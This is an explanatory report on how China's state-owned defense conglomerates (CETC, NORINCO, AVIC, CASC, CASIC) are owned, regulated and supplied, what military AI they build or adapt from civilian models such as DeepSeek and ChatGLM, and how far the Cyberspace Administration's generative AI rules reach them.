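# AI in China's state-owned defense companies and the reach of civilian AI commitments

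## The five companies and the bodies that oversee them

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), get most of their equipment from a few very large defense conglomerates owned by the central government. Five of them make the aircraft, missiles, armored vehicles, radars and command systems that are beginning to incorporate artificial intelligence. They are China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), China North Industries Group (NORINCO), Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC). Each employs more than 100,000 people, and much of their work is secret.

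China also regulates AI publicly and makes promises about it abroad, much of this through civilian bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Whether such a promise would reach a secret weapons program depends largely on whether someone with authority over the program has a duty to apply it and does so. Several bodies hold authority over these five companies. A state commission owns them, an industry regulator licenses them, the military buys from them, and the Communist Party picks their leaders.

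### What they make and where they came from

| Company | Main military products | Ministry it descends from |
|---|---|---|
| CETC | Radar, military communications, electronic warfare, command systems | Fourth Ministry of Machine Building, later the electronics ministry |
| NORINCO | Tanks, artillery, ground-based air defense, guided munitions | Fifth Ministry of Machine Building, later the ordnance ministry |
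| AVIC | Fighters, bombers, transport aircraft, helicopters, drones | Third Ministry of Machine Building, later the aviation ministry |
| CASC | Launch vehicles, satellites, strategic and tactical missiles | Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, later the space ministry |
| CASIC | Air-defense, anti-ship and cruise missiles, shorter-range ballistic missiles | The same ministry as CASC |

Under the planned economy, numbered ministries of machine building, rather than companies, ran China's arms industry. Each ministry ran the factories and research institutes of one branch. The ministries took descriptive names in 1982. Over the following decade or so, the government turned most of them into corporations, which kept the same plants and largely the same people. The electronics institutes stayed under a ministry longer, and CETC dates only from 2002.

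In July 1999 the government split the aviation, space and ordnance corporations in two, hoping that the halves would compete. That is why China has two missile and space conglomerates with confusingly similar names. The aviation halves merged again in 2008 as today's AVIC, and the ordnance halves, NORINCO and China South Industries Group, have since begun to merge too. China South's best-known business was cars. 长安汽车's *关于中国兵器装备集团有限公司重组进展情况的公告* (2025), a stock exchange filing by its listed carmaker, Changan Automobile, reports that the State Council (China's central civilian government) had approved a plan to make the car business a separate central company and put the rest of China South into NORINCO. A later filing, 长安汽车's *关于间接控股股东股份完成过户登记的公告* (2025), confirms that the split went through and that the car shares were transferred on November 3, 2025. It covers only the car shares, so it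 does not show whether NORINCO has received the rest of China South.

The old ministries had also planned, regulated and owned the arms industry, and a series of reforms produced the present division of those responsibilities. The Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, set up in 1982, first combined many of them. In 1998 its military procurement work moved to a new General Armament Department in the PLA, and the commission continued as a civilian regulator. The government created a separate ownership agency in 2003. In 2008 the commission became the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), inside the new Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

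### Inside a conglomerate

NORINCO (中国兵器工业集团) is a fair example of the companies' scale. In a brochure for prospective graduate students, it reports more than 50 subsidiaries and directly managed units, about 223,000 staff and about 580 billion yuan in assets at the end of 2024. It also has over 100 branches and offices abroad. The parent company sets strategy, moves capital around the group and answers to the state as owner, but does little engineering itself.

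Research institutes do the engineering, and many still go by the numbers they had under the ministries. In Nanjing, for instance, CETC's 14th Institute develops radars and its 28th Institute develops command systems. CASC and CASIC have an extra tier of "academies", each with its own institutes and factories. NORINCO's brochure profiles 14 institutes, one of which belongs to China South. They range from a tank design house in Beijing to a Taiyuan institute responsible for fire control, command systems and military software, which has laboratories for unmanned swarms and intelligent control. Several describe themselves as *shiye danwei* (public institutions), which are legally distinct from companies in China. They train their own doctoral students and have the teams and test ranges that a weapon program depends on.

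Besides their institutes, the groups have commercial subsidiaries, some of them publicly listed. CETC's best-known one is Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in Hangzhou. NORINCO's include Jiangnan Chemical, a large producer of industrial explosives, in which another NORINCO subsidiary, Northern Special Energy Group, holds 21.74 percent. These firms have outside shareholders, must publish accounts and major transactions, and sell to ordinary customers. A rule about AI products on the open market could therefore apply to Hikvision but not to a radar institute within CETC.

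### How the National Defense Law divides the work

The State Council, which oversees the ministries, shares responsibility for defense with the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA and is outside the State Council. The National Defense Law (全国人大, *中华人民共和国国防法*, 2020) lists the powers of each. The legislature revised the law in December 2020, and the revision took effect in January 2021.

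Article 14 puts the State Council in charge of defense research and production. The State Council also draws up plans and regulations for building up the country's defenses, and manages defense funds and assets. Under Article 15, the CMC decides what weapons the armed forces should have and plans their development. It has a supporting role in research and production, which the text describes with the verb *xietong* (协同), "to act in coordination with."

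The third item of Article 14 in the revised law leaves the civilian government in the lead on research and production. This conflicts with the report in JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) that the CMC would assume overall responsibility for defense activities, a role it had previously shared with the State Council.

The practical value of the lead is less clear. The CMC decides what the PLA needs, and an institute that develops a missile is working to a military plan whoever formally manages the industry. Article 17 directs the two sides to set up a coordination mechanism for major defense questions and lets their departments hold joint meetings, but it does not settle which side prevails if they disagree.

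Under Article 40 of the law, weapons, equipment and technical results from direct state investment in defense are "defense assets" and belong to the state. On that wording, a target-recognition model that an institute trained with state defense money, for defense use, would be state property. The institute's managers would have limited freedom to dispose of it, because Article 42 bars the institute from diverting defense assets from their defense purpose without approval from the State Council, the CMC or a body authorized by either. Technical results may still have other uses where national rules allow it.

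Article 70 requires China, in its foreign military relations, to observe the treaties and agreements it has concluded or joined. The article does not mention political declarations.

### Ownership

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), a State Council body, acts as shareholder of the central state companies. It grades their performance, and NORINCO says in its brochure that it has received A grades for 20 straight years. SASAC can also merge companies, break them up or move their subsidiaries elsewhere.

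In December 2026, with the State Council's approval, SASAC announced a new central company, China Special Chemical Group, bringing the number of companies it oversees to 101. As 万 reported in *从“做大体量”到“补功能短板* (2026), the first assets all come from NORINCO: its stake in Jiangnan Chemical and the whole of a chemical research group that controls a second listed company. NORINCO is handing over management first and will transfer ownership later, without payment.

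The delay arose because SASAC can reorganize the companies but cannot transfer a weapons business from one to another on its own. Zhou Lisha, a researcher on state companies at Tsinghua University, told the same reporter that such a transfer needs more than SASAC's consent. Where a business does military work, the parties also need approval for changes to national research and production capacity, and they must update secrecy qualifications and weapons licenses. If one of these steps runs late, she said, ownership remains unsettled.

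SASAC could presumably also give its companies instructions about AI, as any owner can. Its role as shareholder would not let it change what the PLA has ordered.

### Regulation of the industry

The State Council (2014) describes SASTIND as the administrative and regulatory agency for defense science, technology and industry, with duties that cover nuclear weapons, aerospace, aviation, armament, ships and electronics. It says SASTIND's top priority is supplying the army. Unusually for a regulator, SASTIND exists to ensure that weapons get made, and it imposes restraint only where doing so serves that purpose or protects secrets.

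SASTIND nevertheless has wide powers. In 2014 it published a catalogue of everything that needed its approval (国防科工局, 2014). The agency licenses research and production of weapons on a controlled list. It also approves arms exports, investment projects that use government money, and the founding of defense laboratories. Senior staff with access to core secrets needed its permission for private trips abroad.

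Two entries show how the authorities overlap. Under the first, a company must ask SASTIND before it sells or leases out key state-funded weapons-making equipment. SASTIND had to consult the General Armament Department, SASAC and the finance ministry, which had 15 working days to reply. If the sale would alter national production capacity, the four had to decide together. Under the second, a license holder that does not want to renew must give six months' notice, and it may not stop its weapons work until SASTIND has made arrangements in consultation with the military. A conglomerate that promised to abandon a line of weapons would still be subject to this rule.

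The catalogue is now more than a decade old, and the General Armament Department no longer exists. SASTIND's position has changed little. It remains under MIIT, and the State Council still used its name in June 2026, when 新华网's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026) reported the removal of one of its deputy heads. Shan Zhongde runs SASTIND and leads its Party group, according to 新京报's *国防科工局：坚决拥护党中央决定* (2026), a Beijing News report from the same week. On December 1, 东方财富网's *国家航天局局长单忠德：推动产业创新* (2026) described him as a vice minister of MIIT and head of the national space agency. His predecessor, who left in January 2025, held the same posts. The only recent change to come to light is an internal one, a new department for commercial space, which the trade site Taibo Network's *Official display* (2025) reported in November 2025.

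MIIT, which houses the arms industry regulator SASTIND, is also one of the ministries that issue China's civilian AI rules, and it co-signed the 2023 measures on generative AI. If a civilian AI rule were ever extended to defense work administratively, MIIT would be the most direct route. But SASTIND's powers come from separate regulations on weapons and military facilities, and MIIT's signature on a rule for consumer services does not make that rule apply to weapons.

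### Purchase

The PLA is the main customer, and it buys through an equipment system under the CMC. The system's central office is the CMC's Equipment Development Department, which replaced the General Armament Department in the 2016 military reforms. The services have their own equipment departments, and a separate CMC commission for science and technology oversees research on emerging technologies.

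According to NORINCO's brochure, a Shaanxi institute that specializes in detonators and igniters has taken on more than 500 projects since 2020 from the Equipment Development Department, SASTIND and a body abbreviated as 军科委, most likely the CMC's science and technology commission. The split between regulator and buyer is therefore not complete, because SASTIND also hands out research projects, but the other two sources are military.

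As the buyer, the PLA has more specific power than an owner or a regulator, and more direct control over design than any civilian agency. It can specify what a system must do, test the system and refuse to accept it. Article 38 of the National Defense Law supports this power by making suppliers answerable for the quality of what they deliver. If the PLA wanted a human operator to confirm every target that an AI system proposes, it could put that in the specification, and the design team would have to build it.

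### Appointment and discipline

The Communist Party's personnel office, the Organization Department, chooses the heads of the most important central companies, including all five conglomerates. The Party also runs the system that investigates and punishes officials and executives.

Cheng Fubo's career shows how the personnel system works. According to 岳's *程福波任国资委主任* (2026), Cheng rose through AVIC's fighter plant in Chengdu and then held government and Party posts in two provinces. He became chairman of NORINCO in April 2024 and of AVIC in July 2025. On June 30, 2026, an official of the Organization Department went to SASAC and announced that the Party leadership had decided to make him its Party secretary. The State Council appointed him SASAC's director three days later. Cheng left the chair of AVIC, one of the central state companies that SASAC oversees, to take these posts. Caixin's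 *China Names Aerospace Veteran Party Chief of State-Assets Regulator* (2026) noted that a longtime defense executive now headed the agency.

Discipline follows the same order, with the Party acting first and the government completing the formalities. In June 2026 the Party's discipline commission announced an investigation of Bian Zhigang, a deputy head of SASTIND, as Caixin's *China’s Anti-Corruption Drive Sweeps Up Senior Defense and Space Official* (2026) reported. SASTIND's Party group met the same day to declare its support. The State Council announced his removal two days later.

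Unlike the other bodies, the Party has authority over both the State Council and the CMC. SASAC and SASTIND belong to the State Council, and the equipment system belongs to the CMC, so none of them can instruct all the rest. Article 21 of the National Defense Law places the armed forces under the Party's leadership, and Party groups inside the companies discuss major decisions before the boards take them. If the top leadership adopted an AI restriction, it could pass it down through the ministries and the military at once. But the Party routinely relies on appointments and investigations, which affect who runs a program and what those people fear, and these are poorly suited to deciding how a particular piece of software should behave.

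### The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the two agencies that foreigners most often meet when they talk to China about AI, are not part of this structure. The CAC is the lead regulator of online content and of AI services for the public. It is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which gives it more political weight than an ordinary ministry. MOST plans and coordinates science policy and guides the ethical oversight of research. A government reorganization in 2023 narrowed its focus. An AFP report carried by TRENDS MENA described a plan to concentrate the ministry's resources on coordination as Beijing pushed for technological self-reliance.

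Neither body issues weapons licenses or holds the state's shares in the conglomerates, which are held by SASAC. SASTIND's 2014 catalogue lists several bodies that share in its decisions, including SASAC and the ministries of finance, commerce and foreign affairs, but neither of these two. This is weak evidence about the CAC, which only acquired its present regulatory role later that year. The PLA funds weapons, with some research funding coming through SASTIND.

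MOST has more influence over the conglomerates than the CAC does. Their institutes also do civilian research, and some take part in national science programs in which the ministry has a say. It can attach conditions to those programs, which gives it influence over the institutes' civilian projects but not their military contracts. The ministry has also had personal ties to the industry. Wang Zhigang, the science minister from 2018 to 2023, had earlier run CETC for more than seven years, but his ministry had no power to license the industry's weapons work.

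Article 14 of the National Defense Law gives authority over defense research and production to the State Council as a whole, so the State Council could assign part of it to the CAC or MOST. It has so far assigned regulation of the industry to SASTIND and ownership of the companies to SASAC. Under this arrangement, engineers on a weapons program would have to follow an AI rule from the CAC or MOST only if a body with authority over the program adopted it.

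## What AI the companies build and whose models they use

The five conglomerates work with AI in different ways, so a rule that covers one kind of work may not apply to another. For example, a limit on training very large models would have little effect on a company that installs finished models in vehicles.

### Training, adapting and integrating

Training a frontier model means building one of the most capable general-purpose models from scratch. The developer collects trillions of words of text, usually with images and computer code. Thousands of specialized chips then process this data for weeks or months to set the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Few organizations can pay for this, and the best known in China are civilian companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

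To adapt a model that another developer has trained, engineers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples from their own field. They can often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of new ones. A block in a language model might contain 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million. One common method trains about 65,500 new parameters for that block, roughly 0.4 percent as many. Open-weight models are the easiest to adapt, because anyone can download, modify and run them without the developer's involvement.

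Integrating a model means connecting it to the rest of a machine or command system, including the sensors, radios, maps, displays and controls. The engineers may leave the model itself unchanged, but they decide what information reaches it, what its output can trigger, and whether a person has to approve the result.

Defense engineers also train small networks for a single task, such as picking out ships in radar images. This training takes so little data and computing power that a limit written for frontier models would rarely cover it.

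### What the PLA's contract notices show

The fullest public evidence comes from the PLA's procurement notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. All three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of the notices announce the winner of a tender, and the rest a purchase from a single supplier. About a quarter give no price.

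To decide which notices concerned AI, the researchers first searched with a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "neural network" and "swarm." They checked the titles of the results against two more lists, one of terms that suggested AI and one of terms that ruled it out. Separately, they used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini to classify each notice against a written definition. The researchers accepted the answer when the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the document and decided.

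The broad definition covers anything that may involve developing or deploying AI, hardware that could carry it, and the collection, processing or labeling of data. Title terms that counted toward AI included "software," "simulation," "server" and "drone." A simulator for training drone pilots could therefore enter the sample even if it uses no machine learning.

The researchers then credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company wherever the subsidiary named one. They sorted the 338 organizations with at least two contracts into state-owned companies, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, but did not sort the roughly 1,200 organizations with only one. Nontraditional vendors are suppliers that do not report being owned by the state, though McFaul and colleagues expect that many have indirect or hidden state ties.

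| | State-owned companies | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations with two or more contracts | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total reported value | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average reported value | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Share of bids that won | 63% | 61% | 61% |

The count of 40 state-owned companies comes from subtracting the other two groups from the total. The figure of about 410 contracts comes from the published averages and the share of notices without prices. The success rates are probably too high for all three groups, because a notice lists at most three bidders.

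CETC won 90 contracts from 155 bids, the most of any state company. CASC, NORINCO, AVIC and China State Shipbuilding Corporation each won 26 or more. CASIC is not in this top five, but the researchers count seven state-owned defense companies among the fifteen leading suppliers of all kinds, so it may be one of the other two.

Research institutes inside state companies won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half of the state companies' total.

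The sample omits classified contracts, and a batch of notices from the first four months of 2023 is missing. The notices with prices add up to only $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's military spending run to several hundred billion dollars a year. The data are better evidence of who takes part in the PLA's open market for AI than of who builds its most important systems.

CSET's companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, may help explain the modest prices. It points to the PLA's use of prototypes and short acquisition timelines, and an early prototype costs much less than equipping a force. The study covers thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, according to CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026).

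### CETC, CASC and CASIC

CETC's AI work centers on command systems and interpreting sensor data. Its 28th Institute won five of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues found, including one worth $5.1 million for a system to gather and use large volumes of data and one worth $1.5 million for the supporting modules of a big-data application. The 54th Institute won seven, including contracts for a drone control simulator and a module of algorithms for data processing and fusion.

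Fusion software combines reports from several sensors into one picture. If two radars each report an aircraft, the software must first determine whether both detected the same one. If so, it merges the two positions, giving more weight to the more accurate radar. Suppose one radar is typically off by 100 meters and the other by 50, and their errors are unrelated. The standard method gives the second radar four times the weight of the first, and the typical error of the merged position falls to about 45 meters. Engineers did this long before modern AI. Machine learning helps more with the harder parts, such as identifying the type of aircraft or matching a radar track to a satellite image.

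CETC also makes drones and the software that lets them fly in swarms, and it advertises a joint command and control system along with versions for the army, navy and air force. The advertising doesn't show how much of this the PLA uses. The US government put the 28th Institute on an export blacklist in December 2022, citing its work in developing, making and acquiring AI chips for the Chinese military.

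CASC is best known for rockets and missiles, but most of its visible AI contracts involve drones. Rainbow UAV Technology, a CASC subsidiary whose drones carry the initials CH, won four, including one for a method of measuring a sensor package's performance on the Rainbow-4 drone and one for a ground control simulator. Another subsidiary, Aerospace Times Feihong, specializes in drones with AI functions. It won six contracts, including one for a micro and small drone system.

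In the Federal Register (2026), the US government named CASC's listed drone business, Aerospace CH UAV, as a Chinese military company. Its stated grounds were that the business is indirectly owned by SASAC and directly affiliated with the PLA. The company's Rainbow drones are established products, but contracts for simulators and test methods are weak evidence that the aircraft themselves use AI to make decisions.

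CASIC has the thinnest public record of the five. McFaul and colleagues mention its partnership with PIESAT, a publicly listed nontraditional vendor that sells automatic target recognition and combat simulation software, and its cooperation agreement with Tsinghua University, a leading civilian center of AI research. Neither shows what AI is in CASIC's missiles. CASIC makes anti-ship and cruise missiles, and recognizing a target in the last seconds of flight is an obvious use of AI, so the record is more likely thin because of secrecy than because of inactivity.

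### NORINCO and AVIC

In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses AI from DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers per hour. The P60 is the best-known example of a conglomerate using a civilian company's model, largely because Reuters included it in a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. The Jerusalem Post carried the review, as did the Taipei Times (2025) in late October.

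Reuters does not specify which DeepSeek model the P60 uses or what the model does. Large language models are poorly suited to steering at speed because they take time to generate each answer. The P60's model may interpret orders or plan routes while other software drives the vehicle. NORINCO and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, and the agency could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

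Some of the AI in NORINCO's vehicles comes from outside suppliers such as Landship Information Technology, which integrates AI into military vehicles. In a February 2025 white paper promoting its services, Landship claimed that its technology, running on Huawei chips, could quickly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft to act on them.

NORINCO has also adapted an existing model. Its Ordnance Science and Research Academy applied in late 2024 to patent a language model specialized in military intelligence, and the patent office granted the patent in May 2025. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, translated the main parts of the patent. The model is based on ChatGLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University.

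The academy's method begins with five kinds of intelligence: open sources, human sources, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical data on weapons. Engineers organize each kind differently, for example as a network of contacts between people or a record of signals over time. They then use this material to build nine datasets on subjects such as intelligence reports, tactics and commanders' information needs.

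The nine datasets supply material for two more. The first holds current intelligence, which the system retrieves when a user asks a question. Military specialists check and add to the second, a set of instructions and expected answers for fine-tuning ChatGLM. Users then prompt the model through templates that specify its role, task, context, data and answer format. One template is for commanders who need follow-up plans for possible battlefield outcomes.

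This patent is a clear case of a conglomerate adapting a civilian model, but a patent can describe a design that no one has built. Recorded Future also warns, in the summary of the same study, *Artificial Eyes*, that developers and sellers of such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

In August 2026, NORINCO was preparing to show Fuxi, a humanoid robot for reconnaissance, patrols and work in dangerous places. Operators can control its movements remotely in real time, according to People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026).

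In early December, Chinese state television showed a humanoid robot in a helmet and body armor at a weapons test range, crawling and working with three four-legged "robot wolves." The Russian technology site CNews identified NORINCO as the maker. The South Korean outlet iNews24 reported that there are prototypes for combat engineering, reconnaissance, and defense against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, but that it is not known whether combat units have any. The footage came out just before the Zhuhai air show, which opens on December 7. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, the robot also copies an operator's movements and is not fully autonomous.

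AVIC also has a humanoid robot, the Fengxing-001. *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications* (Feng, 2026) described it at a robot conference in Beijing in August. AVIC has been developing it since 2024 for aircraft manufacturing, ground maintenance and loading missiles onto planes. AVIC staff said that two or three of the robots could do a loading job that now takes four to six people, but this is a sales estimate for a machine still in development.

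AVIC's design institutes have also taken an interest in language models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, report that a senior figure at the Shenyang institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. Experts connected with the Chengdu institute, which also designs military aircraft, have written in favor of military use of DeepSeek. The Shenyang case involves only ordinary use of a finished model by aircraft designers, not AI built into an aircraft.

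### Which examples are in service

| Company | Example | Kind of work | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETC | Data fusion and big-data systems | Integrating, perhaps with small specialized models | Contract awards |
| CASC | Rainbow and Feihong drone projects | Integrating | Contract awards, mostly for simulators, testing and small drones |
| CASIC | Partnerships with PIESAT and Tsinghua | Unclear | Cooperation agreements |
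| NORINCO | P60 vehicle with DeepSeek | Integrating | Public unveiling |
| NORINCO | Military intelligence model from ChatGLM | Adapting | Patent |
| NORINCO | Humanoid robots | Integrating | Demonstrations and prototypes |
| AVIC | Fengxing-001 robot | Integrating | Exhibition of a machine in development |
| AVIC | DeepSeek in aircraft research | Ordinary use of a finished model | Statement by a senior engineer |

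None of these sources shows a PLA combat unit operating one of the AI systems in the table, which is more a gap in public knowledge than a sign that the PLA has none. A contract award shows that the PLA was willing to pay for a system, but award notices rarely reveal whether it worked or how many the PLA went on to buy. Exhibitions show a working machine but not whether anyone has ordered it. Experts quoted in Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) said the true extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite public displays of drones and robot dogs.

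### Civilian models and chips

The language models in these examples come from the civilian sector. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Recorded Future judges it very likely that the PLA and the defense industry have also built intelligence tools on foreign models, including ones from Meta and OpenAI.

DeepSeek's models suit military buyers partly because they can run on Chinese-made hardware. Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers credit the models with reducing the computing power needed for advanced reasoning, which makes it possible to use less advanced domestic chips. A military user can also run an open-weight model on a closed network without sending data to the developer.

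For the same reason, the use of DeepSeek in a vehicle does not show that the company DeepSeek took part. NORINCO could have downloaded a model without any help, and the public evidence on the P60 does not show whether it did. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

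Some PLA experts have doubts about these models. Specialists at its artillery and air defense academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms in the field, according to Cheung and Lau. Smaller models reason less well and sometimes make unstable or dangerous suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defense research institutes have also complained of uneven response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. Much of an integrator's work is fixing such problems.

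The chips are both Chinese and American designs. Reuters identified 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven defense-linked universities that mention Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from export to China in 2022. The same institutions filed 15 applications that mention Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand products enabled nothing new and that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military.

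WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business records, found the A100 in 177 procurement records. It reported that PLA units, shell companies and state-owned enterprises kept obtaining restricted chips after each new round of US controls. "State-owned enterprises" is a broad category, so this does not show that any of the five conglomerates bought them.

The evidence on the conglomerates themselves points more toward Chinese chips. Landship runs its targeting software on Huawei hardware. CASC has bought AI hardware from Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company that builds mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips. These purchases are for running and adapting models, and they are weak evidence of whether anyone in the group is training a large one.

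### Whether any of the five trains large models

The CSET procurement study, the Reuters review, the Jamestown analysis and the Recorded Future study do not identify a large general-purpose model that any of the five companies trained from scratch. Among their civilian subsidiaries, Hikvision, CETC's surveillance camera maker, comes closest. It sells its own family of large models, called Guanlan, mainly for interpreting video and other sensor data. A model that recognizes vehicles or safety violations in a video feed does not compete with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's general models.

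State-owned companies can train large AI models, so state ownership is not what holds the defense conglomerates back. China Telecom, a civilian company also owned by the central government, said it had trained two large language models entirely on domestic processors, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. In January 2026, MindSpore (2026), Huawei's software project for building AI, announced TeleChat3, an open model in the same series with more than 100 billion parameters.

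A defense conglomerate has less reason than China Telecom to build a general model. China Telecom can sell one to businesses across the economy, while a missile institute can download a strong model for free and spend its money on missile development. Secrecy also makes training harder. PLA researchers quoted by Recorded Future complained that they had too little text on defense technology to train language models, and that using state secrets for training was difficult.

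The conglomerates could have a secret program to train a large model that doesn't appear in the public record. CETC is the most plausible candidate, given its electronics expertise and the US allegations about its chip work. But in the best-documented cases, the conglomerates started from someone else's model even for sensitive purposes, as with NORINCO's intelligence patent, and nothing so far suggests that they have stopped doing so.

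### State companies or private suppliers

Analysts disagree about who delivers most of the PLA's AI. Charles Sun, a policy analyst, argues in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (The Diplomat, 2026) that private firms do, not the state's defense industry. He cites CSET's finding that close to three-quarters of the organizations that won contracts were nontraditional vendors, and Cheung and Lau's finding that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into PLA tools.

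His explanation has two parts. US export controls have made private firms more dependent on Huawei chips and on the state's goodwill, which gives them a reason to seek military work. DeepSeek's models are also freely available, so the advantage tends to go to small IT companies, which can turn a model into a working product fastest. Cheung and Lau similarly suggest that state companies are more cautious and slower to adapt.

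McFaul and colleagues conclude instead from their own data that state companies and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties still lead, while an emerging class of vendors plays a substantial part.

The two sides disagree largely because they count different things. The three-quarters figure is a share of organizations, most of which are small suppliers. The 243 nontraditional vendors won about three contracts each on average, and the top one, the speech recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20, while CETC won 90. State companies also took 63 percent of the money reported in the sorted organizations' notices. The three-quarters figure also covers only organizations with at least two contracts, although Sun presents it as covering all the winners.

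Sun's case is stronger for DeepSeek products, but that market is small. Cheung and Lau found dozens of relevant documents over six months on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

Sun's main example, Shanxi 100 Trust, also complicates his argument. The company has 266 employees and clearance for classified projects, and it has won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents. Sun takes the ban as a warning that contract counts are a poor measure of capability. If so, they are also a poor measure of who delivers most of the work.

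For most major weapons, however, the PLA historically let only state companies compete, and it usually bought from a single supplier without open bidding. McFaul and colleagues treat the TB-001, an armed drone made by Sichuan Tengden, as one of the first known exceptions. Tengden, a nontraditional vendor, sold the drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden still has ties to the state, since a former deputy director of AVIC's Chengdu design institute founded it and provincial governments invested in it.

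On balance, the conglomerates still lead in large systems and in money, while private firms are more numerous and probably turn new models into products faster. The two groups also work together. A NORINCO vehicle might combine a DeepSeek model, Huawei chips and a private company's targeting software, with NORINCO responsible for making them work together.

### Which limits would affect the companies

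A limit on frontier training would probably fall on DeepSeek, Alibaba or China Telecom first. Such limits often use a threshold of computing power, and adapting a model takes far less than frontier training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸, one-millionth as many.

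NORINCO's intelligence model would almost certainly fall below any threshold aimed at frontier developers, as would a small network for recognizing tanks. Integrating an existing model may involve no training at all.

A training limit would still affect the conglomerates indirectly. If DeepSeek and its competitors stopped producing stronger models, NORINCO would have nothing better to download, and it would need far more chips and staff to train a replacement. The effect would be slow, because the models already on its computers would keep working and its engineers could keep improving the sensors, software and training examples around them. For the same reason, limits on what civilian suppliers may sell would restrict the companies' access to future models more than their use of the models they already have.

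Limits on use would affect the conglomerates much more directly, because an integrator decides how a model behaves inside a weapon. If a rule required a person to approve each target, NORINCO might have to change the displays, the communications link and the conditions under which a vehicle can fire. It would also have to decide what the vehicle does when jamming cuts off the operator. NORINCO and its subcontractors would have to do all of this work even if the model came unchanged from DeepSeek.

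## What the Cyberspace Administration's rules cover and leave out

The CAC regulates AI mainly as a service that people in mainland China can use, so most of its rules depend on who the users are. A defense conglomerate may have to register one product with the CAC but have no obligations to it for another. For example, a conglomerate could use the same underlying model for a public chatbot, an assistant that helps its own engineers design equipment, and a command system for the PLA.

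### Article 2 of the generative AI measures

The main rule is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. The CAC issued it with the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security. SASTIND and the CMC are not among the issuing bodies.

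Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer services that produce text, images, audio, video or other content "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China." A later paragraph excludes companies, research institutions and other organizations that develop or apply the technology without offering such a service. The exclusion depends on the phrase 未向境内公众提供 in the official Chinese text, "not provided to the public in mainland China."

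The exclusion names both companies and research institutions, so it covers a conglomerate and many of its institutes. The list ends with the Chinese word for "and others," so it could also cover a PLA unit. A PLA unit hardly needs the exclusion, though, because a system that only soldiers use is not a public service.

The exemption depends on whether the public can use a system, not on what it is used for. The measures do not mention the armed forces or weapons. A missile institute that uses a language model internally has the same exemption as a toy maker, and a defense company that opens a chatbot to the public gets no exemption for being a defense company.

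Article 22 defines a provider as any organization or individual that offers generative AI services, including through a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A conglomerate could therefore count as a provider without running a chatbot.

However, Article 22 does not define "the public," which matters for products sold only to other organizations. The law firm Zhong Lun wrote in its analysis of the April 2023 draft that regulators still had to clarify whether serving only business customers counted as serving the public, and the final definitions do not settle the question.

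### How the April 2023 draft was wider

The CAC published a draft for comment on April 11, 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. In their translation, Article 2 covers the "research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as services to the public. The draft had no exclusion for internal work, so on this reading an institute that fine-tuned a model for its own engineers would have come under the rules.

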